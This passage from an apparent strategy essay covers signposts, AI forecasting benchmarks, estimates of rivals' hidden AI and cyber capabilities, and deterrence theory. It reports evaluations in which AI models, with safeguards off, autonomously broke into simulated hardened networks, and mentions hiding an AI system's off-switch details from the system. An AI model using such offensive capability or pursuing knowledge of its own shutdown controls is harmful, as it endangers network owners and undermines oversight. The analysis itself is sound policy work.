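| The rival needs more than 14 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack | Yes | Yes |
| Utilities will go on installing fixes within 14 days | Yes | Unlikely, because the ministry inspects them |
| The same agency will run the rival's attacks | No | Yes |

Only the assumption about the rival's speed is both critical and vulnerable. The ministry cannot observe that speed, so it measures a substitute. Each month its staff give newly published flaws to the best AI models on the market and time how long the models take to build a working attack. That time is 40 days when the plan begins and halves every six months, so it will fall to 14 days after about nine months.

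If the ministry set the signpost at 14 days, it would learn only that the assumption had already failed. Dewar devotes part of the book to linking signposts with warning times, and here the warning time determines where the signpost should go. If utilities need six months to introduce faster repairs, they have to start when the result is 28 days, because it will halve to 14 while they work. The result will reach 28 days about three months into the plan.

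If the time halved every three months instead, the signpost would have to be at 56 days. The result is already below that, so the ministry should start at once. It should also start at once if it believes the rival's secret tools are six months ahead of those on the market.

As a shaping action, the ministry could pay software makers to send fixes to utilities before publishing the flaws. As a hedge, it could rehearse cutting substations off from outside networks. The rival cannot easily fake the signpost, because the ministry runs the test itself.

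### DeepSeek and strategic technological surprise

Langan-Riekhof and Lin similarly define a strategic technological surprise as a technology-related development that unexpectedly invalidates "core planning assumptions", alters a strategic domain and requires a major response. It must surprise those responsible for policy, so an event can be a strategic surprise even if specialists expected it.

Their main case is R1, an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It shocked US policymakers, who had assumed China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers. Scientific papers, patents and commercial activity had shown Chinese developers' progress. Officials did not talk often enough with the people who followed that work.

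Outside observers had also assumed that better AI always required more advanced chips, which US export controls kept from China. Chinese engineers instead wrote software tailored to the chips they could get. Programmers had known this technique for decades but largely dropped it as computing power got cheaper. As a signpost, the performance of Chinese models might have revealed this workaround, which a count of advanced chips would not have shown.

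*Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026) describes an earlier mistake of this kind. In the 2010s many analysts dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance in semiconductors because they assumed that China would not bear the costs. China accepted "good-enough" production standards and went on to make advanced 7-nanometre chips at home. Bick and Potter expect such judgements to become harder as rivals catch up, since a small gap is easier to misjudge than a large one.

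Langan-Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that the definition lets policymakers partly decide which surprises are strategic, since a surprise qualifies only if it warrants a major response. A government could make a minor surprise qualify by overreacting to it.

### Brenner's case that surprise will continue

Planners will probably still need signposts for such events, even with AI forecasting. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise. One reason is missing or false data. North Korea remains hard to spy on, and adversaries can use AI to produce convincing fakes in bulk. A system trained only on past events will also tend to rule out events that have never happened, as analysts did in 1962 when they judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

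Closed minds are another obstacle. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. A more accurate forecast is little help to someone who has already rejected its conclusion. Brenner also cites a paradox named after the scholar Michael Handel: the riskier an attack seems, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less risky. Programmers can train an AI system to account for this, but attackers can also factor the system into their plans.

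### What AI forecasters achieved in 2026

The first half of Brenner's prediction has held up well. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It had extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this would happen in November 2026, so it happened about four months early but well within the range the institute gave.

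Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems have been catching up with human results that have not been updated since. Another objection is that forecasters receive the market's current price on questions taken from prediction markets, so a system could do very well on those questions by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had significantly beaten the market price.

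The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. A team of the ten best systems trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. By summer the gap was 0.26 points. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) finds this far too small to show that people were better. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

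The AI systems trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20 points in the first four tournaments. Anyone extending that trend in a straight line would have predicted a wider gap in 2026, but the result was near-parity.

These results weaken one of Brenner's reasons. The top system on ForecastBench searches for current information before it answers, so it does not rely only on the past events in its training data. But the results are weak evidence about whether surprise will end. The spring questions, on things like Tesla's quarterly deliveries, closed within about five months, while a submarine programme runs for decades. Somebody also had to think of each question, and strategic surprises often involve events that nobody thought to ask about.

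Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most questions, but it makes forecasts less accurate when the status quo is about to end.

Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as how a rival would respond if the planners' own side deployed a new weapon. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that experts still believe the best human forecasters are ahead. Only one choice plays out in real history, so researchers are testing AI systems on a strategy game, where the researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

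### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters have done worse on the progress of AI, the capability many planners most need to predict. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In one of his examples, from summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set in mathematics, that year. A single forecast proves little, but most of the errors have been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

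People who extended the steepest trends made the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75 percent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap in practical work, where estimates based on benchmarks implied that AI could handle tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI reported from its own internal use, and 41 times longer than Google did. Planners therefore have to specify whether an assumption is about test scores or useful work, because the same forecast can be too low for one and too high for the other.

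Political effects may be even harder to predict. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions about 2026 and finds that most of the technical ones held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

AI forecasters may be most useful to planners for watching signposts, which can be written as short-term questions with clear answers. RAND's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, developed with Metaculus, already combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts. The ministry in the power-grid example could ask AI forecasters every week how likely its test result is to fall below 28 days by the end of the quarter. Their answer would cover only the models on the market, so the ministry would still have to estimate how far ahead the rival's secret tools were.

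## Estimating a capability that cannot be seen

The ministry in the power-grid example could test the AI models on the market, but it had to guess how far ahead the rival's secret tools were. Analysts can narrow such a guess by calculating the most a rival could do with its visible resources, extending the trend in public technology, watching for side effects, spying, or attempting the feat themselves. Some of these methods give an upper limit and others a lower one, and several famous errors came from treating a limit as a forecast.

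### Upper limits from visible resources

A secret programme needs materials, electricity, skilled people and money, which are often harder to hide than the result. Suppose satellite images show that a rival has connected a new data centre to a 100-megawatt power supply. An advanced AI chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the building can run at most about 71,000 chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, the most computing the rival could put into one model in 90 days is

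*71,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations*

Analysts then look for a tighter limit. If trade records show that only 30,000 such chips have entered the country, the maximum falls by more than half, unless the rival has smuggled in more. Staff numbers and budgets give looser limits. A laboratory with 200 researchers probably can't run 50 large projects at once, but teams vary widely in what they achieve, and AI agents can now do some of the work.

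Even the chip count can mislead in both directions. The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, reported in 2026 that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips but that none had received any. An analyst who counted approvals would therefore have overestimated China's supply. The publication also reported a congressional committee's conclusion that DeepSeek had relied at least partly on restricted American chips, which a count of legal deliveries would have missed. Without an agreement that allows on-site inspections, analysts have few ways to determine how many chips China has.

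A rival can also become more capable without more computing power. If its programmers halve the computing that a model needs, one data centre can do the work of two. US officials overlooked this possibility before DeepSeek's engineers got more out of the chips they had. The calculation also doesn't show how much of its capacity the rival uses for AI, since a data centre that could train a model for breaking into networks may be streaming films instead.

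### Lower limits from public technology

A rival can usually buy, rent or copy what is on the market, so its hidden tools are probably at least as good as the public ones. To estimate how much better they are, analysts add a lead, the number of months by which secret work is ahead of public work. If a capability doubles every six months, a two-month lead makes the secret version about 26 percent better than the public one, and a one-year lead makes it four times as good.

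The lead is itself secret, and sometimes there is no public trend to extend. Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974. American academics began publishing the same ideas in 1976, and GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997. An outsider who read every journal on the subject in 1975 would have had no reason to suspect the method existed.

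### Side effects

Testing or using a capability often leaves traces. On 3 September 1949 a US weather aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust, which revealed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb five days earlier.

Cyber capabilities are harder to infer from the traces they leave. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* describes a joint warning in June 2026 from the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that three months later, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials cited the large number of newly discovered flaws as evidence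 that the change had begun. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month. Attacks still did not seem to have risen by a comparable amount.

Then on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks therefore seem to have started increasing at about the time when their absence looked reassuring. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, largely with widely available tools and cheap open models. The rise showed how fast known tools were spreading, but little about what any government was holding back.

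### How much silence is worth

When no side effects appear, planners have to decide how reassured to be. That depends on how likely the capability would have been to show itself if the rival had it. Let *p* be the planner's belief that the rival has the capability and *d* the chance that it would show itself within a year. If false alarms never happen, then after a silent year

*new belief = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

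Suppose a planner believes there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has the capability, and a year passes with no sign of it. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have the capability and 900 would not. If the capability has a 20 percent chance of becoming visible within a year, 80 of the 100 would show no sign of it, along with the 900 that have nothing to reveal. The planner's belief therefore falls only to 80 in 980, or about 8 percent. If the chance of it becoming visible is 80 percent, only 20 of the 100 would show no sign, and the belief falls to 20 in 920, or about 2 percent.

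Several years of silence may not make the planner more confident that a rival lacks the capability, because the rival might acquire it in the meantime. Suppose that a rival without it has a 2 percent chance of getting it at the end of each year. In the first case, that raises the planner's belief that the rival has the capability from about 8 percent back to exactly 10 percent, so the planner could watch a silent rival for decades without becoming any more confident.

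Repeated silence is also weaker evidence that a rival lacks a capability when a single mistake could hide it every year. Suppose the rival can't acquire anything new, but there is an even chance that analysts are watching for the wrong sign and would never detect the capability. If they are watching for the right sign, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting it each year, if it exists. Five silent years then lower the estimated probability that the rival has the capability from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent, and another fifty would barely change it. Adding a different kind of sensor would help more than waiting.

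Generous and colleagues wrote that the absence of known AI breakthroughs should not reassure anyone, which in effect assumes that *d* is close to zero. This is reasonable for a new way of breaking codes, which its owner can use for years without anyone noticing, but less so for a long-range missile, which its owner has to test in the open. Planners can estimate *d* from secret programmes that later came to light, but the estimate will tend to be too high because it leaves out the best-hidden programmes.

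### Human and technical espionage

Satellites can photograph a building but not the plans of the people inside it. Intercepted calls and messages reveal more about those plans, but interception cannot reach a computer with no outside connection. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) argues that human agents will become more valuable as AI spreads. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, expects AI to make technical collection so cheap that no government gains much of an advantage from it. A human agent could still report what leaders intend, what an isolated computer holds, or how an AI system's off-switch works, which its owners would hide from the system.

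AI can also contaminate intercepted evidence. Mulligan imagines a government that fakes ten phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An analyst who picked one of these calls at random would have a 1-in-11 chance of hearing a real conversation. A well-placed agent might know which calls were real, even without knowing what anyone said.

Agents may become less trustworthy, because anyone with a plausible job title can use a language model to invent secrets and forge documents to support them. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose one agent in 20 is lying. At 98 percent accuracy, the system would flag 68 of every 1,000 agents, and 19 of those would be honest. At 80 percent, it would flag 230, of whom 190 would be honest.

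Meeting human agents is getting more dangerous because security services can keep years of camera footage and use AI to search it for suspicious patterns. Mulligan accepts that governments may have fewer agents as a result, though each agent's reports may be more valuable. He also doubts that the officers who recruit agents would recognise an important remark about AI or chipmaking, and wants all of them to get basic training.

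### Attempting the feat

A government can show that a capability is possible by developing it itself. Generous and colleagues argue that American research used to give a fair idea of what rivals could do, because everyone drew on the same science and worked at a human pace. But AI systems can follow paths that no researcher has considered, and no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might find. They therefore propose that the United States run such a search itself at an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where agents would generate and test ideas for defeating US defences. The aim is to warn officials after a powerful AI model is created but before it spreads to others.

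The search has to be large because a rival needs only one success. Suppose each attempt has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a working attack. A government that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, while a rival that makes 100,000 has about a 63 percent chance. A government's failure to find an attack is therefore weak evidence that a rival that searches harder will also fail. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the figures exaggerate the value of a large search.

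A successful search would show only that an attack is possible, not that the rival has found it. It would also create the very attacks the government fears, and a spy inside the facility could steal them. Generous and colleagues guess that adversaries already use AI agents to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, or soon will. They offer no evidence for the number, and they work for a laboratory that stands to gain from the proposal. There is still a good case for a smaller trial, at least for problems whose answers are easy to check.

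Langan-Riekhof and Lin suggest another version, in which scientists and engineers try to achieve a rival's goal under the rival's constraints. A team limited to the chips China could get might have thought of rewriting the software to suit those chips. Langan-Riekhof and Lin warn that such exercises fail when participants know too little about the rival's culture and end up making the choices they would make themselves.

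### Past errors

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 came about four years sooner than US intelligence had expected. A CIA memorandum of July 1948 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and the agency gave the same date again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. Langan-Riekhof and Lin cite the 1948 memorandum but put the error at five years or more, which is too high.

US officials had expected a shortage of uranium ore to hold the Soviet Union back. Their upper limit on Soviet progress was wrong because the Soviet Union mined poorer ore instead, some of it in occupied Germany and Czechoslovakia, and stole a description of the American plutonium bomb through its spies at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American one.

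In 1956 American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960, but it had fewer than 200. They had worked out how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed that the Soviet Union would build that many, as the US Air Force would have wanted to. Soviet leaders preferred to spend the money on missiles.

In the "missile gap" that followed, analysts judged in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961 satellites had photographed much of the country, and the estimate of missiles ready to launch fell to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high. The Soviet Union had successfully tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, but it was so cumbersome that the Soviets built only a few launch sites and waited for a better model. Analysts had correctly judged that the Soviet Union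 could make the missile but overestimated how many it would deploy.

Planners can't correct for this history by always assuming the worst or always discounting it. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared a decade of US forecasts with what the Soviet Union went on to build, and found that most of those from the 1960s were too low.

The 2002 estimate on Iraq was a different kind of error. US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but US forces found no such programme after the invasion. According to Langan-Riekhof and Lin, the agencies relied on Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his record of deception and his obstruction of inspectors. Analysts also had in mind that inspectors had discovered in 1991 that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than anyone had thought. One of their main sources on biological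 weapons, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, later admitted that he had made up his story.

Many analysts in 2002 took the lack of direct evidence of Iraqi weapons as a sign of skilful concealment. By the calculation above, a belief that Iraq was good at hiding things would have justified giving the lack of evidence little weight, but not becoming more confident that Iraq had weapons. That would have required a lack of evidence to be more likely for a country with weapons than for one without them.

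### How far ahead unreleased AI models are

AI developers use new models internally before releasing them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, AI Frontiers, August 2025) says this delay lasts months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. It would not release that model for months. Companies need some of this time for safety testing, but they also have a reason to delay selling a model that speeds up AI research, because selling it would help competitors catch up.

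The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from mid-2026, estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones early that year and that the gap was probably widening. By November the gap seems to have been large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Employees were debating whether to release future models at all. OpenAI told Mills its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

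If companies stop releasing their best models, outsiders can no longer rely on the trend in public models to judge progress. Progress would appear to slow even if it continued inside the laboratories. Outsiders would depend more on indirect evidence, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased model. Anthropic chose to publish that proof, but a company could easily keep a new way of attacking networks secret. The America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into some leading developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, because they have never released a model.

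Rivals may see more than the public does. An AI model is a file, so a spy who copies it gets the capability as well as the knowledge that it exists. AI Frontiers cites a RAND scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand the most elite attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting level two. A planner who thinks a rival may have stolen a model has to assume that the rival is at least as capable as that model makes it, even if it has few chips.

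### How far behind China is

Published estimates of China's lag mostly compare public Chinese models with public American ones. The Cipher Brief gives a range of three to six months, which the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model. It also cites a broader estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. CyberScoop puts open models in general six to eight months behind the leading companies. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American capabilities. He cited briefings and hearings with industry leaders but gave no measurement.

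None of these figures compares the best models that each country has. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it has not made public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. An analyst can at least write down how the hidden parts combine:

*true lag = public lag + American internal lead − Chinese internal lead*

Suppose the best public Chinese model is seven months behind the best public American one, and American developers' internal models are two months ahead of their public ones. If Chinese developers release everything at once, the true lag is nine months. If they hold models back for six months, it is three. If capability doubles every six months, the best American model would be 2.8 times as capable as the best Chinese one in the first case and 1.4 times in the second. Comparing the public models more precisely would barely narrow that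 range, because most of the uncertainty is in how far each country's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

### The UK cyber test

Governments can reduce some of this uncertainty by testing models themselves. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the hardest one in every completed run. That simulation's network had stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, failed every attempt at it.

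Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer of the two successful models succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Testing without safeguards is realistic for a hostile state, because a government that had built or stolen such a model could remove them, but a criminal using the public version would face them. The lack of a security team is a bigger limitation, because a real company might notice an intruder within five hours. Twelve successes are also a small sample, consistent at the usual 95 percent confidence level with a true success rate as low as 78 percent.

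Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". The best measured result had gone from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in about eight months. Once a model passes a test every time, the test gives only a lower limit on the model's capability, and the institute will need a harder one to find the upper limit. Writing for Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, Peter Haigh concluded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

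### How soon others can afford a known capability

Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, planners need to know when others will be able to do it. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling steeply. If it fell 13-fold a year, for example, a search that costs $1 million in computing today would cost about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three.

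This applies to the cost of running models, not of building them. Training a leading model still takes a great many chips, and lower running costs don't help a group without a suitable model. But a group that can't train one may be able to wait six to eight months for an open model of similar ability, if CyberScoop's figure holds. At $50 a run, money is already a minor obstacle to the kind of attack the British institute simulated, and access to a model is the main one. Cheaper computing matters more for searches like the one Generous and colleagues propose, in which a group with a fixed budget could make 13 times as many attempts each year at the assumed rate.

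### From a strong model to a military capability

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in AI means little militarily, because armed forces take years to turn the technology into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most programmes get stuck between a prototype and something that soldiers trust. They need clean data, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to older equipment that wasn't designed for AI. Most military AI systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. Under its contract with the Pentagon, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so engineers can't build them into weapons.

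A rival's armed forces face similar delays, which give planners time and evidence. If a rival's laboratory gains a capability today and its army needs three years to adopt it, the army will have to buy equipment, train units and hold exercises during those years. Analysts can watch for all of these, much as they watched for missile sites in 1961. Science may also advance faster than the rival's weapons programmes, as it may with the planners' own.

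Adoption times vary, however, and Estes warns that a three-month lead can disappear if the other side is better at putting its tools to use. An air force that wants AI to fly its fighters has to rebuild or replace the aircraft, but an intelligence agency that already breaks into foreign networks could start doing so with a better model within days, without any new equipment that satellites could photograph.

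## How hidden capabilities affect deterrence and preventive attack

A government that has found a way into a rival's networks has good reason to keep it secret, because the rival would fix the flaw if it found out. But a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but the Americans learn of it only when an attack is already under way.

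### Concealing and revealing

Most weapons, such as tanks, keep working after an enemy learns about them, but the clandestine capabilities that Green and Long study may stop working altogether. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not develop countermeasures, such as quieter submarines. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost. DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a history of the US Navy's undersea listening system, links the leak to a ring that included John Walker, a navy warrant officer.

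A government could announce that it has a hidden capability without giving details, but its rival may think it is bluffing. A demonstration is more convincing, but it may show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

Suppose a government would suffer losses of 100 in a war, or 60 if its secret weapon works. While the weapon stays secret, the chance of war is 10 percent, so the expected loss is 6. If the government reveals the weapon and the enemy finds a complete countermeasure, losses in a war would rise to 100, so revealing it reduces the expected loss only if the chance of war falls below 6 percent. If the enemy can't counter the weapon, losses would stay at 60, and any fall in the chance of war makes revealing it worthwhile.

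Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a capability when they have another way to do the same job and the adversary may struggle to counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems. The United States had good reason to hide the programme, because it was unusual and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses cheaply. In 1983, by contrast, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Soviet officials were lying about how Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

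A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that shows it can hit ships at a certain range but keeps the missile's technical details secret. The United States seems to have done something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while feeding it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

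Secrecy causes problems in wartime too. Holmes points out that crews may use a weapon badly if they have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Few officials know about every secret programme, and those who do are usually too busy to work out how the programmes fit together.

Under Green and Long's tests, a government should usually hide a single piece of attack software, because once it is revealed, the target may need only a day to fix the flaw it exploits. But a government whose AI finds new flaws every week can use up one in a demonstration and keep the rest, so it may be able to deter a rival without losing much.

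### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Green and Long's 2020 article deals with long competitions. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024) examines when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. Jensen and three co-authors, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, use a mathematical model of two states bargaining and find three situations in which revealing the weapon makes sense.

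A state may have reason to reveal a hidden weapon in three situations. In the first, it is much stronger than its rival realises, and it can correct the mistake by revealing the weapon instead of sending ships and bombers. In the second, the two are about equally strong and the rival is taking reckless risks, perhaps because its leaders are in trouble at home. Seeing the weapon may make them reconsider. In the third, the state's forces have done badly in another war. Jensen expects Russia to show off new technology because its losses in Ukraine have lowered other countries' estimates of its strength.

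All this depends on the rival noticing the weapon and changing its estimate, so Jensen wants governments to study how a rival's leaders think and to combine any demonstration with diplomacy. Jensen prefers a model to historical cases because states conceal or exaggerate their power, which makes the record uneven. The uneven record also makes the model's advice hard to check. Timing matters more than the three situations suggest. A crisis may last a few weeks, which is too short to build a defence against a new missile but long enough to repair software.

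### How secrets and shifting power cause wars

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was private information, meaning what a government knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not.

Suppose that countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100. A war would cost each of them 20, and each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 30. Now suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent. A now expects 80 − 20 = 60 from fighting, so it rejects an even split that B considers fair. If B knew about the weapon, it would expect 20 − 20 = 0 from fighting and would willingly offer A 70. A can claim to have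 the weapon, but it would have a reason to claim this even if it were bluffing, and proving it might help B counter the weapon. The two may therefore fight a war that costs them 40 in total, even though both would be better off if A took 70 and B took 30.

Fearon's second answer applies even when neither side hides anything. Suppose A and B are evenly matched this year, but both know that A will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year. B would then expect to lose by fighting, so A could demand the whole territory. A can promise now to settle for half, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, while waiting may be worth little more than one year's use of half the territory. Jensen also lists a third cause, a dispute over something neither side will divide, and gives Taiwan as an example.

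Revealing a capability can remove one cause of war, uncertainty about an opponent's strength, but worsen another, the incentive to attack before the opponent grows stronger. If A shows B a finished weapon, B may decide to settle. But if A shows B a prototype that will be ready in a year, B learns that it has a year to attack first.

Cyber operations can create private information without anyone building a new weapon. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

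### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described another route to war in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either man may shoot out of fear that the other, who is also afraid, is about to shoot him.

Suppose a country would lose 60 units in a war if it strikes first, 100 if its enemy does, and nothing if there is peace. Striking first makes sense only if the country puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 percent. Now suppose its leaders begin to suspect that the enemy has a secret way to disable their command system. If they expect to lose 300 units by being struck first, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Even if the secret weapon does not exist, the enemy may realise that these leaders are more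 nervous and more likely to attack, which gives it more reason to attack first.

Trusted second-strike forces make preventive attack less likely, but analysts disagree about how secure these forces are. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that they have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe, because the United States became good at tracking submarines and mobile missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect these forces even against very advanced AI, but they add that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

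### When a preventive attack looks worthwhile

Schelling's householder fears being shot in the next few seconds. A government considering a preventive attack fears that a rival will become stronger later, and it usually has time to do a calculation:

*attack if: chance of the rival's advantage × loss it would cause > cost of attacking*

Suppose a rival's advantage would cause a loss of 100 and attacking would cause a loss of 20. Attacking then looks worthwhile if the chance that the rival has the advantage is above 20 percent. If analysts put that chance at 5 to 40 percent, the expected loss from waiting is between 5 and 40, so their estimate doesn't show whether attacking is better. Using the midpoint, 22.5 percent, would favor attacking by 2.5, but the analysts never said that the midpoint was more likely than 15 percent, which would favor waiting.

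The calculation also assumes that the attack is certain to work and that the rival does not retaliate. The attack might instead have only an even chance of working, or there might be a 30 percent chance of retaliation causing a loss of 150, which would add 45 to the expected loss.

| Assumptions about the attack | Attack looks worthwhile if the chance of the advantage is above |
|---|---|
| It always works and the rival does not retaliate | 20% |
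| It works half the time and the rival does not retaliate | 40% |
| It always works and the rival may retaliate | 65% |
| It works half the time and the rival may retaliate | Never worthwhile |

Once the planner accounts for possible retaliation, the estimate of 5 to 40 percent settles the matter, because the whole range is below 65 percent. The planner no longer needs better intelligence about the rival's programme, but the answer now depends on the estimate of retaliation, which may be just as uncertain.

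False alarms matter because governments act on warnings. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 rivals in this position are about to gain the advantage. A warning system detects 80 of them but also wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. After a warning, the chance that the danger is real is 80 in 260, or 31 percent. That is enough to justify an attack if nobody retaliates, even though more than two-thirds of attacks would hit a rival that was not about to gain the advantage. If the system gave twice as many false alarms, the chance would fall to 18 percent, and an attack would not be justified even without retaliation. A mistaken attack could also give the rival a reason to start the programme that the attacker feared.

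Governments have seriously considered preventive attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### What would make a lead in AI decisive

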